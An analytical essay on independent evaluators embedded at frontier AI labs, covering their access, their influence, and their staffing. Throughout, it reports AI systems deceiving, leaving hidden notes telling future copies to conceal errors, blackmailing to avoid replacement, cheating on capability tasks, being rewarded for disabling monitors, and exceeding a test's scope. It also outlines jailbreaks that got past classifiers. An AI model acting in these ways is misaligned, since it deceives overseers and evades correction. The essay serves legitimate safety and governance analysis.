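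Apollo can talk only to employees OpenAI has approved, though Apollo can suggest names. If another employee approaches the team, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. That would probably discourage someone who wants to raise a problem discreetly.

### How the two arrangements compare

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
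| Length | Amodei promised an ongoing arrangement | Four months |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims about subversion |
| Access | Roughly that of in-house risk teams | Material relevant to the claims, for agreed models and periods |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information and usually model architecture | Anything OpenAI withholds on technical, security or intellectual property grounds |
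| Contact with staff | Staff may share information as with a colleague | Approved staff, with OpenAI's involvement before substantive talks with anyone else |
| Redactions | Narrow categories defined in advance | Confidential information, including evidence |
| Response to redactions | METR can say whether they were justified | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

METR has clearly better terms at Anthropic than Apollo has at OpenAI. METR can follow a lead from a model to the company's management, while Apollo would need a new agreement to investigate anything outside its four claims. Anthropic also listed in advance the categories of information it can redact, so it can't easily add one after seeing an embarrassing draft. OpenAI can redact "confidential information", which could describe almost anything inside a company.

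OpenAI's programme has the advantage that four organisations will examine its models from different angles. Anthropic has given its deepest access only to METR, so it would be harder for anyone else to notice what METR's approach misses.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story on Boise State Public Radio's site, reports that many AI safety researchers thought the November terms fell far short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx thinks conversations with employees matter because "they tell you what you're missing."

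OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and can use a process for getting statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting "deep access" to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

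Evaluators who can query unreleased checkpoints and read training records have much deeper access than most evaluators had a year earlier. An employee, however, can talk to a colleague without permission and come across a problem by accident. An assessor who can see only the material relevant to four claims has much less opportunity to do either.

OpenAI presented the programme as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, which calls only for independent assessment. Mowshowitz finds that plausible but notes that the company did not mention Altman's September pledge. He is glad that OpenAI voluntarily commissioned useful work from credible organisations, and hopes the pilot will lead to the access Altman described.

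OpenAI had also dismissed three employees who worked on safety, who later said they feared the company was retreating from its promise on embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the two organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack. After the November announcement, he called Altman's pledge "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

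Korbak's former job gave him more knowledge than most critics have of what evaluators need, though OpenAI has just dismissed him. Anyone can check his criticism of the terms by comparing them with the pledge, regardless of why he was dismissed. Boise State Public Radio's account of the dismissals includes no explanation from OpenAI and doesn't establish that the employees' views on evaluators played any part.

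### What evaluators have asked for

Apollo Research published its own principles for embedded evaluation on 30 September. Under its framework, the developer commits to a specific claim that could turn out to be false, and the evaluator reports publicly whether the evidence supports it. Readers can then see what the evaluator tested, and the developer can't easily change the question after an unfavourable result.

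Apollo's OpenAI contract follows this format but provides less access than Apollo wanted. In posts published the day before and the day after its principles, Apollo argued that meaningful outside testing requires "employee-equivalent access" and that evaluators need deep and persistent access. A four-month project with a list of approved employees is neither employee-equivalent nor persistent. UA.News reports that Apollo calls the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights.

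A list of claims can also omit something neither side thought of. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* therefore recommends continuous assessment with broader access. Evaluators would get any information they asked for unless the lab gave them a specific reason for refusing. They would publish a detailed report at least every quarter, including any recommendations the lab had not yet addressed.

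The paper also proposes that, after a report, the lab make one senior employee formally accountable for the response and publish a plan for the recommendations it accepts. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the lab's board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust or OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Without such a procedure, a lab could give evaluators excellent access and then not act on their findings.

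### From a claim to a verdict

Apollo's first claim, that training did not encourage subversion, is very hard to test without the lab's training records. If a model earned higher rewards by disabling a monitor, for example, training could teach it to do so again.

OpenAI found that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. An assessor would want to know whether the training had rewarded those notes, but couldn't learn this from the notes alone.

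Suppose a training run contains a million episodes, each an attempt at a task. The assessor first makes the claim precise: in this run, attempts to subvert oversight did not earn higher rewards than other attempts at the same tasks. It also decides in advance what counts as subversion, so it can't adjust the definition to suit the result.

The lab's monitor has flagged 2,000 episodes. The assessor reads 400 of them, chosen at random, and confirms subversion in 100, which suggests about 500 real cases among the flagged episodes. It then reads 3,000 unflagged episodes and finds none, but a sample of that size could still contain no cases if the true rate were as high as about 0.1%. Across roughly a million unflagged episodes, the monitor might have missed as many as 1,000 cases.

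Next, the assessor compares rewards. On one group of coding tasks, subversive attempts earned 0.7 on average and the others 0.4, so training was encouraging subversion there. The assessor gives the same tasks to an early and a late checkpoint, and the rate of subversion rises from 1% in the early one to 6% in the late one. A more capable model might notice more opportunities, so the assessor also tries tasks where subversion had earned nothing extra. If the rate stays at 1% on those, the rewards are the better explanation for the rise.

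The lab's records of its own response matter too. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says the company tracks signs of misalignment throughout reinforcement learning and uses them to decide whether to continue or modify a run. In the example, the records show that staff corrected the scoring late in the run. A test of the final checkpoint shows that subversion fell to 2%, so the correction helped but didn't completely undo the effect.

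The assessor would then report that the evidence does not support the claim, because training rewarded subversion in one group of tasks. It would add that the developer corrected the rewards, and that the behaviour became less common but did not disappear. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI could have confidential task details and reward figures redacted, and Apollo could explain that readers could not judge the size of the effect without them. If an engineer said that staff had known about the problem for weeks, Apollo would need an attestation or a dated record before publishing that.

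A favourable verdict would also have limits. It would apply to one run and depend on the assessor having recognised any subversion it saw. The other three claims are meant to catch some of what the first misses.

OpenAI found that models which often reason about what a test is looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This is surprising because a model that recognises a test has a reason to behave well in it. The tests were still informative, since models that did better in them tended to do better in real use. But assessors can't assume that test results always make a model look safer than it is, and they need records of real use to check.

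### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares METR's role to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks to spot dangers before they reach the public. The problem is similar in both cases, as big banks and frontier labs understand their own risks better than any outsider does. Anthropic acknowledges that the parallel is imperfect.

The biggest difference between bank examiners and METR's evaluators at Anthropic is legal authority. US law lets examiners look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The bank can't choose or remove its examiners, and their regulator can order it to make changes. METR is at Anthropic because the company invited it, and it has no power to order the company to do anything.

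METR has more freedom to speak than bank examiners, who generally have to keep their findings confidential. Confidentiality matters less for examiners because their agency can act on what they find. METR's main power is to publish, so a redaction that would be a minor inconvenience to a bank regulator could leave METR with no way to make its point.

Banks are also examined by larger teams. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, doubts that six people can audit a frontier lab. He adds that bank examiners rotate and follow procedures established over decades.

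Rotation helps prevent capture, in which examiners come to see things as the company does, even without bribery or threats. People who share an office with a company's staff hear its explanations every day, learn how hard the work is, and may start to find its compromises reasonable. In 2014, Carmen Segarra, a dismissed examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, released secret recordings that she said showed her colleagues being too deferential to Goldman Sachs. The New York Fed rejected her allegations. Capture should be a greater concern for evaluators who need the company's permission to stay than for examiners who work for a regulator with legal powers.

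Some features of the METR arrangement could make capture more likely. The six use Anthropic's equipment, and its staff treat them much like colleagues. They can't show their evidence to most of METR, so the people best placed to tell them they have become too sympathetic to Anthropic can't see it. Rotating the team would help, but each new member would need time to learn Anthropic's systems, and few people have the necessary skills.

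Apollo Research's fixed term gives its staff less time to grow close to OpenAI, though they may want a second contract. Apollo's recusal rule covers financial interests, but not friendship or coming to agree with the company over time.

A second team that looks at some of the same evidence offers better protection because it has not spent months with the same people. OpenAI's programme may provide this by accident, since METR and Apollo will both study how its models behaved during training. Apollo should finish around March 2027 if the four months began in November. If one of them reports a problem in a run where the other saw nothing wrong, readers will have good reason to ask why.

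## Do their findings change what the labs do?

However much an evaluator sees, it can't make a lab act on what it finds. A lab that takes a finding seriously might repair the model or its safeguards, delay or cancel a release, or change a company policy. Even if it does none of these, the finding may leave the public better informed. It is usually easier to show that a change happened than that an evaluator caused it:

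| Effect | Evidence that it happened | Evidence that the evaluator caused it |
|---|---|---|
| A fix to a model or safeguard | The attack or bad behaviour no longer appears when someone repeats the test | The lab's own staff had not found the problem |
| A delayed or cancelled release | The lab missed a planned date or never released the model | Internal records show that the decision followed the outside finding |
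| A change in company policy | Old and new versions of the policy differ, and the lab explains why | The lab had no plan to make the change |
| Better public knowledge | Outsiders learn something they did not know | The lab would have kept it private or got it wrong |

Usually only the lab has the records that could show what caused a change, so outsiders have to rely on what it chooses to publish.

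### The advice against releasing Claude Opus 4

Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early version of Claude Opus 4 for sabotage and deception, partly to catch what its own tests might miss. Apollo found that this version used strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. In some tests it forged legal documents, left hidden notes to future copies of itself, or tried to write self-spreading computer worms. Apollo thought these attempts probably wouldn't have worked in practice, and that the model wasn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe by scheming. But the model deceived so often when deception was useful that Apollo advised against deploying it, publicly or inside the company.

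In the system card for the finished model, Anthropic says that its own staff had already seen similar behaviour. They attributed most of it to the early version obeying harmful instructions too readily. Most of Apollo's tests told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", so they were likely to expose this fault. Anthropic had also accidentally left a relevant dataset out of the training. It restored the data, made several other rounds of changes, and judged that it had largely solved the problem.

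Anthropic released the finished model in May 2025 without results from Apollo's tests on that version. Based on similar scenarios of its own, it believed that the model now behaved roughly like others already in use. Repeating Apollo's tests would have been a much more direct check.

Anthropic would probably have fixed the fault anyway, because its own testers had found that early versions readily planned terrorist attacks when told to. Apollo's advice may have made the work more urgent, but the system card doesn't show that it delayed the release, or that Anthropic ever intended to release the early version. Anthropic's response also doesn't address Apollo's advice against using that version internally.

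The effect on public knowledge is easier to see. Fortune (2025) reported Apollo's advice from Anthropic's system card when Google and OpenAI were facing criticism for late or missing cards. Even without Apollo's work, readers of the card would have learned that the model could behave badly. In one of Anthropic's own tests, the model attempted blackmail in 84% of runs, though the researchers had designed the test so that its only alternative was to accept being replaced. Apollo added a comparison with other frontier models it had studied and a plain recommendation, which Anthropic chose to publish.

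### Repairs to safeguards

The best evidence that labs fix the flaws evaluators find comes from the government institutes' work on safeguards. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. CAISI at first thought attackers couldn't exploit them, but then combined them with a hijacking attack, which tricks an agent into following someone else's instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time, and could let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

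CAISI apparently found these flaws after the product's release, so users had been exposed to them for a while. OpenAI would presumably have fixed anything this serious, whoever reported it. CAISI's contribution was finding a combination that its own experts had nearly dismissed and that OpenAI's staff might have missed for longer.

UK AISI worked with OpenAI from May 2025 on the safeguards that stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. AISI could test prototypes, switch off some protections, and read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. The two teams met about once a week. AISI would find a way past the safeguards, OpenAI would strengthen them, and AISI would try again. This produced more than a dozen detailed reports, which led OpenAI to change the product, how it enforced its rules, and how it trained its filters.

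According to OpenAI, AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger by the end. Finding a universal jailbreak, which works on a wide range of harmful requests, now took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI had switched off account bans for AISI, but an ordinary attacker would probably have been banned before succeeding.

Anthropic gives a similar account of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect and block jailbreaks. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the two institutes found weaknesses before and after deployment. One attack got past the filters by falsely claiming that a human had reviewed the request, and Anthropic patched the flaw. Another used encoded messages to create a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards to block the whole class of attack.

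Both labs had other people looking for flaws, so they might have found some of these anyway. OpenAI mentions more than 5,000 hours of testing in other campaigns, and Anthropic pays members of the public for reports. A lab could show how much an outside team added by publishing the overlap between their findings. If the lab's team finds 20 flaws and the outside team finds 12, with 4 in common, the outside team has added 8. The lab's team has also found only a third of the outside team's flaws. If the teams searched independently and every flaw was equally easy to find, the lab's 20 flaws would be about a third of the total, so there would be about 60 flaws. Both teams tend to find the easiest flaws, though, so even 60 would probably be too low.

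Neither lab published figures like these or said how often attacks succeeded before and after the repairs. NIST credited CAISI's research with concrete security improvements, and UK AISI welcomed the labs' posts, but both referred readers to the companies' accounts. Those accounts are plausible, because three of the four organisations had little to gain from inventing technical details that the fourth could contradict.

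A lab also has good commercial reasons to make repairs like these, because they protect its customers and rarely require it to give up a product. OpenAI's willingness to fix two security flaws within a business day is therefore weak evidence that it would cancel a profitable release.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews make it easier to trace an evaluator's influence, because METR lists its objections and notes which ones Anthropic dealt with. An early draft of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published review listed 3 and 9. The difference isn't an exact count of Anthropic's corrections, because some issues in the published review were new and Anthropic had also dealt with some that METR raised separately.

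One particularly important correction concerned Anthropic's argument that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, so monitors that read the reasoning would probably notice a plan for sabotage. The argument is weaker if training has put pressure on that reasoning, because the model may have learned to leave incriminating thoughts out. METR asked about this in a checklist of assumptions, and Anthropic answered that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

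This is stronger evidence of an evaluator's influence than anything in the Claude Opus 4 case, because Anthropic had given a doubtful answer and looked into it at METR's request. Anthropic might have found the problem later anyway, since an internal team was reviewing the same report. But Anthropic read METR's account before publication and asked for no changes. Anthropic also suggested ways to reduce such pressure on future models, as METR had recommended. These suggestions could become company policy, but they aren't evidence that Anthropic carried them out.

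METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) records another round of revisions, this time for Claude Opus 4.6. Such revisions improve a lab's argument but don't change the model. METR sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February, and Anthropic returned a revised report on 3 March. METR then removed two significant issues and six minor ones from its review. One significant issue was that Anthropic had focused on misalignment from reinforcement learning, although it could also come from other stages of training. The other was that Anthropic had not stated clearly enough, in testable terms, which abilities a model would need for sabotage.

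METR's main objections remained. It thought Opus 4.6 might recognise Anthropic's alignment tests, and that Anthropic had too little evidence of the limits of the model's abilities. While measuring the models' time horizons, METR had caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs and Opus 4.5 in 5, though it had not checked the two models in quite the same way.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim about automated research. This finding depended largely on a survey in which Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model met this threshold. According to the review, five had at first answered differently, and Anthropic had contacted them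 to clarify. One of the five never directly answered the question.

METR expected Anthropic to correct this and dropped the issue from its updated review. It kept more serious objections that a change of wording couldn't fix. For example, the lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so the answer of an employee who put the chance at 45% would have counted as evidence of low risk.

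METR said it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It agreed that the risk was very low based on its own tests and the lack of any reports that the model had automated a key field of research. Readers of METR's review learned that Anthropic's reassuring conclusion was probably right but poorly supported, which they could not have learned from Anthropic's report.

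### Findings that came late or had no visible effect

All three reviews came after Anthropic had released the models, so they could not have delayed the releases. In March, METR (2026) said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been publicly available for weeks without a major incident. An evaluator that needs this kind of evidence can't be as confident before a release.

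METR was involved earlier with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that anyone can download and train further. Before releasing it, OpenAI tested whether a malicious user could train it to exceed the company's danger thresholds. METR (2025) reviewed the methods and made 17 recommendations, which went to OpenAI's researchers and its Safety Advisory Group. The scope was narrow, and OpenAI had to approve METR's post about the work. But in the model card, OpenAI listed outside recommendations under "Recommendations Implemented" and "Recommendations Not Adopted". Few labs publish such a list, which lets readers see when a company has turned down outside advice.

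Anthropic's response to some of METR's advice is harder to trace. In March 2026, METR recommended expanding the monitoring of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from 10% to nearly 100%. METR didn't say in its review whether Anthropic agreed. METR also wanted Anthropic to state that its conclusion assumed that no other major AI developer was using Claude at scale, perhaps with weaker safeguards. Anthropic had included this condition in its 2025 report, but left it out of the 2026 report, even the revised version. Anthropic may have acted on both points later.

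UK AISI's test with live internet access led OpenAI to promise changes to testing. OpenAI says AISI told it on 3 August 2026 that models had gone beyond the scope of the test. The promised changes included clearer procedures for reporting incidents, and OpenAI said it would work with other labs and evaluators on shared practices. GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model involved, was already public.

Labs' safety policies seldom commit them to a particular response. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the 12 companies they studied used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. The policies often left unclear who would make the final decision. Several companies also measured risk relative to their competitors, so a lab could justify releasing a dangerous model by pointing to a similar one already on the market. Even if an evaluator proved that a model had a dangerous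 ability, the lab could have no duty to withhold the model.

### The criticism that evaluation helps the labs

Some campaigners who want governments to ban superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, argue that outside evaluation does more harm than good. They think testing protects the public only if someone has to act on a bad result, and they say they know of no model that a lab has blocked, postponed or restricted because of an outside evaluation. The cases here include no release that was stopped, delayed or restricted for that reason, although labs rarely publish the reasons for a delay. Outside testing has led labs to strengthen safeguards, but these campaigners would regard that as a minor gain if the labs keep trying to build superintelligence.

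They also think evaluators put the burden of proof on the wrong side. When experts disagree about whether a technology could cause human extinction, they argue, its developers should have to prove it is safe before continuing, but evaluation lets the labs continue until someone else demonstrates a danger. UK AISI says its tests are not comprehensive and that it does not aim to declare any system safe.

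Defenders reply that evaluators didn't create this situation. In countries like the US and the UK, companies can generally sell a new product until lawmakers restrict it, so those who want restrictions have to make the case for them. US law didn't require drug companies to prove that their drugs work until 1962. That change followed public outrage over a drug disaster, and the government already had an agency and earlier rules to build on. Defenders see evaluators as developing the tests and expertise that a future AI regulator would need.

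In its reviews, METR asks whether a lab's evidence justifies the lab's conclusion, which partly puts the burden of proof back on the lab. In May 2026, METR found that Anthropic's evidence did not justify its conclusion. METR says it would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information if it had had no outside evidence. But it accepted the conclusion, partly because months of public use had produced no reports of the feared harm. Someone who thinks labs should prove safety before release would object to counting that public use as evidence.

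Critics also say that evaluators lend the labs credibility by testing models for free, listing the labs as partners and rarely mentioning extinction. Outsiders may take this as a sign that the danger isn't urgent. Even an accurate finding can mislead. A minister who hears that current models pose very little risk of catastrophe may watch the next generation less closely. METR's Frontier Risk Report did warn that the danger would grow within months, but people may remember only the reassurance.

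Brundage and colleagues support outside auditing, and the benefits they list include more confident investment in frontier AI and more confident deployment. People who want the labs to stop would see both as drawbacks. Brundage and colleagues want the confidence to be justified, and they warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". They propose rules to stop labs from shopping for lenient auditors, and waiting periods for staff who move between labs and auditors. Their case for auditing depends partly on these safeguards, which do not yet exist.

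The charge that evaluators mislead the public is strongest when a lab can advertise a test but hide an unfavourable result. It is weaker when the criticism is public, as with Apollo's advice or METR's review of the survey, though a lab may still gain credibility by inviting criticism. The campaigners have no good evidence that this makes governments less willing to regulate, but the question remains open. Their case would be supported if a government cited an evaluation as its reason for dropping a planned restriction.

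Finally, the campaigners argue that evaluation takes people and money away from efforts to restrict AI development. This assumes that the same people and money would otherwise have gone to those efforts and achieved more there. That is doubtful for staff, since many researchers who can test frontier models might otherwise work at a lab. It is more plausible for donations, because a foundation that supports METR could easily have funded a campaign instead. But campaigns also benefit from test results. For example, campaigners for a ban have used Anthropic's blackmail experiment to show the public how models can behave.

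Defenders also assume, without proof, that lawmakers will eventually use this groundwork to make labs act on bad results. There are some signs that they will. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own safety policy, though what counts as a violation is unclear. If lawmakers go no further, the labs will have gained credibility from outside evaluation while keeping control over their releases. The best answer to the campaigners would be a case where an outside finding led a lab to give up a release that its own staff thought was safe, but no such case is public.

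## Do evaluators need more resources and more peers to keep pace?

METR's founder, Beth Barnes, thinks the labs are moving faster than outsiders can check them. In a May 2026 statement quoted in *The situation we are in* (Haggstrom, 2026), she called METR and other independent organisations "woefully under-resourced" and said they were struggling to build benchmarks fast enough, respond to all the labs' safety claims, and run every evaluation that companies and governments asked for.

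Her complaint supports a broader argument for expanding the field, with three premises:

1. The labs' models, releases and internal use of AI are growing faster than the evaluators' staff, computing power and tests.
2. This leaves risks that nobody outside the labs has examined, and some of them are serious.
3. More money and more evaluation organisations would close the gap.

Barnes leads an organisation that depends on donations, so the argument needs evidence from other people too. It could also be right that evaluators are falling behind on serious risks but wrong that money would fix this, for example if a lab withholds the evidence.

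### Staff, computing power and new models

METR had about 30 staff in April 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* By October it still had fewer than 50 full-time staff, CNBC reported, while the leading labs employed thousands. The totals exaggerate the imbalance, because many lab employees work in sales, law or customer support and produce nothing METR would evaluate. But the six METR employees at Anthropic make up more than a tenth of METR's staff, and they cover only one company.

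The labs' use of AI is growing much faster than METR's staff. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October, at the prices customers pay, up 62% from September. METR's staff took about six months to grow by a similar proportion. Usage at the 90th percentile reached $23,000 a day, more than double the September figure.

An evaluator can match this for a short time if the lab supplies the tokens. The three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of tokens in six days, or roughly $22,000 per person per day, which is close to what OpenAI's heavy users consumed in October. METR couldn't work like this for long on its own money. Twenty researchers using agents at that rate for 250 days a year would need $110 million in tokens, more than the $71 million in donations that METR announced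 in August. At the median OpenAI rate they would need $12 million, which METR could probably afford.

New models also arrive faster than evaluators can study them in depth. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.6 had twice the time horizon of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released only two months earlier. Claude Mythos Preview overtook Opus 4.6 within about three months. METR's study of AI research at Anthropic took 11 weeks to address one question at one company, and the answer was changing as newer models arrived. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 had given a speedup of 1.7 times. METR's estimate of 1.9 was higher because it included newer, unreleased Anthropic models.

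Some critics think these comparisons overstate how fast AI is improving. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can score, and that AI does much worse on real research. OpenAI's figures support him. In October, its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. This implies a 50% time horizon of a few hours at most, well below METR's estimates for models released months earlier. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration on several measures since 2024, but warned that it might not extend to work that is hard to check.

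Naam's evidence counts against the claim that AI systems will soon do months of work alone, but it is weaker evidence that evaluators are keeping up. The share of two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed doubled between March and October, and the amount of agent activity that needs monitoring also rose quickly. If benchmarks misrepresent real work, evaluators also need better tests, which take more staff to design and mark.

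### The ceiling of METR's tests

METR's task suite shows the lag most clearly. Few of its tasks would take a person more than 16 hours, and the hardest take about 30. To locate a model's limit, METR needs many tasks that the model can't do. As models complete the longest tasks, the upper end of METR's estimate becomes little more than a guess.

For Claude Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the central estimate, then about 14.5 hours, to something like 8 or 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview then reached the limit of what the task suite could measure.

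The result for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 was even less certain, because the model sometimes cheated. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours if it counted the cheating runs as failures, which would place Sol slightly below Opus 4.6. The estimate rose to more than 270 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time human work, if METR counted those runs as successes.

An invented example shows how much the scoring of cheating can matter. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 20 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. If cheating counts as failure, the odds of success are 3 to 7. On the simplest version of METR's curve, where doubling a task's length halves the odds, the 50% horizon is 20 × 3/7, or about 9 hours. If cheating counts as success, the odds are 8 to 2 and the horizon is 80 hours. Longer tasks that the model clearly failed would bring the two estimates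 closer, but METR had too few of them.

Neither way of scoring is obviously right. A model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task, but it might have been able to do it without cheating. METR would have to block the cheat and run the test again to find out, and that takes time.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that models have exhausted the suite only if success means getting a task right half the time. At an 80% or 95% success rate, even Mythos Preview has plenty of room to improve on the suite. This is a good point about whether a business could rely on the model, and UK AISI already uses an 80% rate for its cyber tests. But an attacker may need only one success. If nobody notices the failures, a model that succeeds half the time has an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts, so evaluators also need to know the 50% horizon.

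METR has since expanded its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, reports METR's new results for public models. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes tasks far longer than the earlier ones and some that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. The 16-hour ceiling may therefore be out of date, but METR took six months to publish the replacement after Mythos Preview reached that ceiling.

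### What longer tasks cost

METR times programmers on its tasks and pays them at least $50 an hour. Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task, about four weeks of full-time work, would cost at least $8,000. Timing three people on each of 20 such tasks would cost $480,000. Even at four times the hourly rate, the total would be less than 3% of METR's new commitments.

Finding the people would be harder. METR would need 60 experienced programmers with four free weeks each, or fewer people for longer, and Lee suspects that many would have to quit their jobs. Some would give up or make mistakes. METR can instead estimate a task's length without timing anyone, which is quicker but makes the time horizon less reliable.

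The work also takes time, which more money can only partly reduce. If the horizon continues to double every four months, it will grow almost threefold in the six months METR might spend designing, testing and timing a new set of tasks. METR has to build tasks for models that don't exist yet, and may guess wrong about what those models will find difficult.

Evaluators can't yet hand this work to AI. One task in the November update asked models to design new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In another, models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. If AI speeds up easily checked work much more than work that requires judgment, it may help the labs build models more than it helps evaluators decide what to test. Evaluators still benefit somewhat, because they also do plenty of ordinary programming.

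### The risks nobody outside has examined

An evaluator that falls behind does harm only if it misses something important. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs expects this at Anthropic. He told Global Security Mag that evaluators with the same access as employees also face the same volume of documents, and that a team of six would spend most of its capacity keeping up.

Labs also study these risks themselves. OpenAI says the working weeks its researchers recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September 2026, because it hired researchers and moved existing ones to the work. If a lab's own team studies a risk well, an outside study may add credibility but little safety. Internal teams evidently don't find everything, though. METR found new weaknesses in the monitoring of agents at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and the government institutes found ways past safeguards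 that the labs had already tested.

The most serious gap is in models that the labs use privately. On 80,000 Hours, Barnes warned against letting an arbitrarily large gap grow between what labs have internally and what anyone has meaningfully overseen. The internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack falls in that gap. By contrast, the hundredth evaluation of a customer-service chatbot built on an older public model would hardly matter. Evaluators with limited staff can examine the most dangerous uses first, so each extra project should on average matter a little less than the one before.

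This part of the argument doesn't depend on believing AI is about to cause a catastrophe. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the fear of a government overthrow within months as an outlier even among people worried about AI, and notes that many of their assumptions remain hotly contested. But AI agents did attack real organisations in 2026, breaking into Hugging Face and trying to slip malicious code into an open-source project.

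### How many people the work would take

The pilots at OpenAI offer a way to estimate how many evaluators would be enough. Apollo Research has six people there for four months, which makes 24 person-months. Repeating this twice a year at each of the six companies that signed the White House Accord would take 24 × 2 × 6 = 288 person-months, or 24 people working all year.

This assumes that every company needs the same effort, that four months is long enough for a useful assessment, and that a team can move straight from one company to the next. Different assumptions give very different answers:

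| Arrangement | Person-months a year | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Six people for four months, twice a year, at the four companies in METR's Frontier Risk Report | 192 | 16 |
| The same at all six signatories | 288 | 24 |
| Six people all year at all six | 432 | 36 |
| Twelve people all year at all six | 864 | 72 |
| Twelve people all year at all six, with a second team repeating the work | 1,728 | 144 |

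Four may be the more sensible number of companies for now, since Nvidia, one of the six, mainly makes chips. But all these figures leave out holidays, training, and the months evaluators spend developing new tests. If staff can spend only two-thirds of their time on assessments, the estimates rise from 24 to 36 and from 144 to 216.

METR's study at Anthropic allows a rough check on the estimate of 24 people. Mother Jones reports that four researchers worked on the study for 11 weeks, which is 44 person-weeks for one question. At that rate, four questions twice a year at six companies would take about 41 people, so 24 looks low for anything beyond a narrow set of claims.

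Even 216 people would be few compared with the thousands who work at the labs. But 24 is about half of METR's staff, counting operations and policy people as well as researchers. They would also have to understand how a frontier model is trained and be able to argue with the engineers who trained it.

### Money and the hiring shortage

Salaries for a team of that size aren't the obstacle. Business Standard, citing Business Insider, reports that METR has advertised pay of up to $503,000. At that rate, 24 people would cost about $12 million a year before overheads, so METR's recent commitments could cover their salaries for almost six years.

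Barnes told Business Insider that METR, which then had about 35 employees, had raised substantial funds but was struggling to hire enough researchers because talent, rather than money, was scarce. In an earlier fundraising appeal, METR also described finding excellent researchers and engineers as its central constraint, but said that fundraising limited its recruitment "to some degree" because lab pay was rising so fast. Money seems to have been one of several limits on hiring, and METR's new donations have eased it without ending the shortage of researchers.

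Besides pay, the labs offer researchers access to the newest models, far more computing power and sometimes shares. Anthropic went public in autumn 2026, so its employees' shares now have a market price. This makes leaving more expensive for those who would forfeit shares, but others may now be rich enough to take a lower salary.

People with the right skills are also scarce. A good programmer or statistician can learn to judge a lab's arguments about how it trained a model, but experienced staff have to teach them, which takes time away from evaluations. An organisation that doubles its staff in a year may therefore do less evaluation work for part of that year.

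METR has had some success in hiring. Its progress report for March to June 2026 describes "strong interest from candidates" and hires from top PhD programmes. METR also gave permanent jobs to some of its best infrastructure contractors and recruited operations and policy staff, including a chief operating officer. METR's staff shortage therefore seems to be worst among researchers who already understand frontier models.

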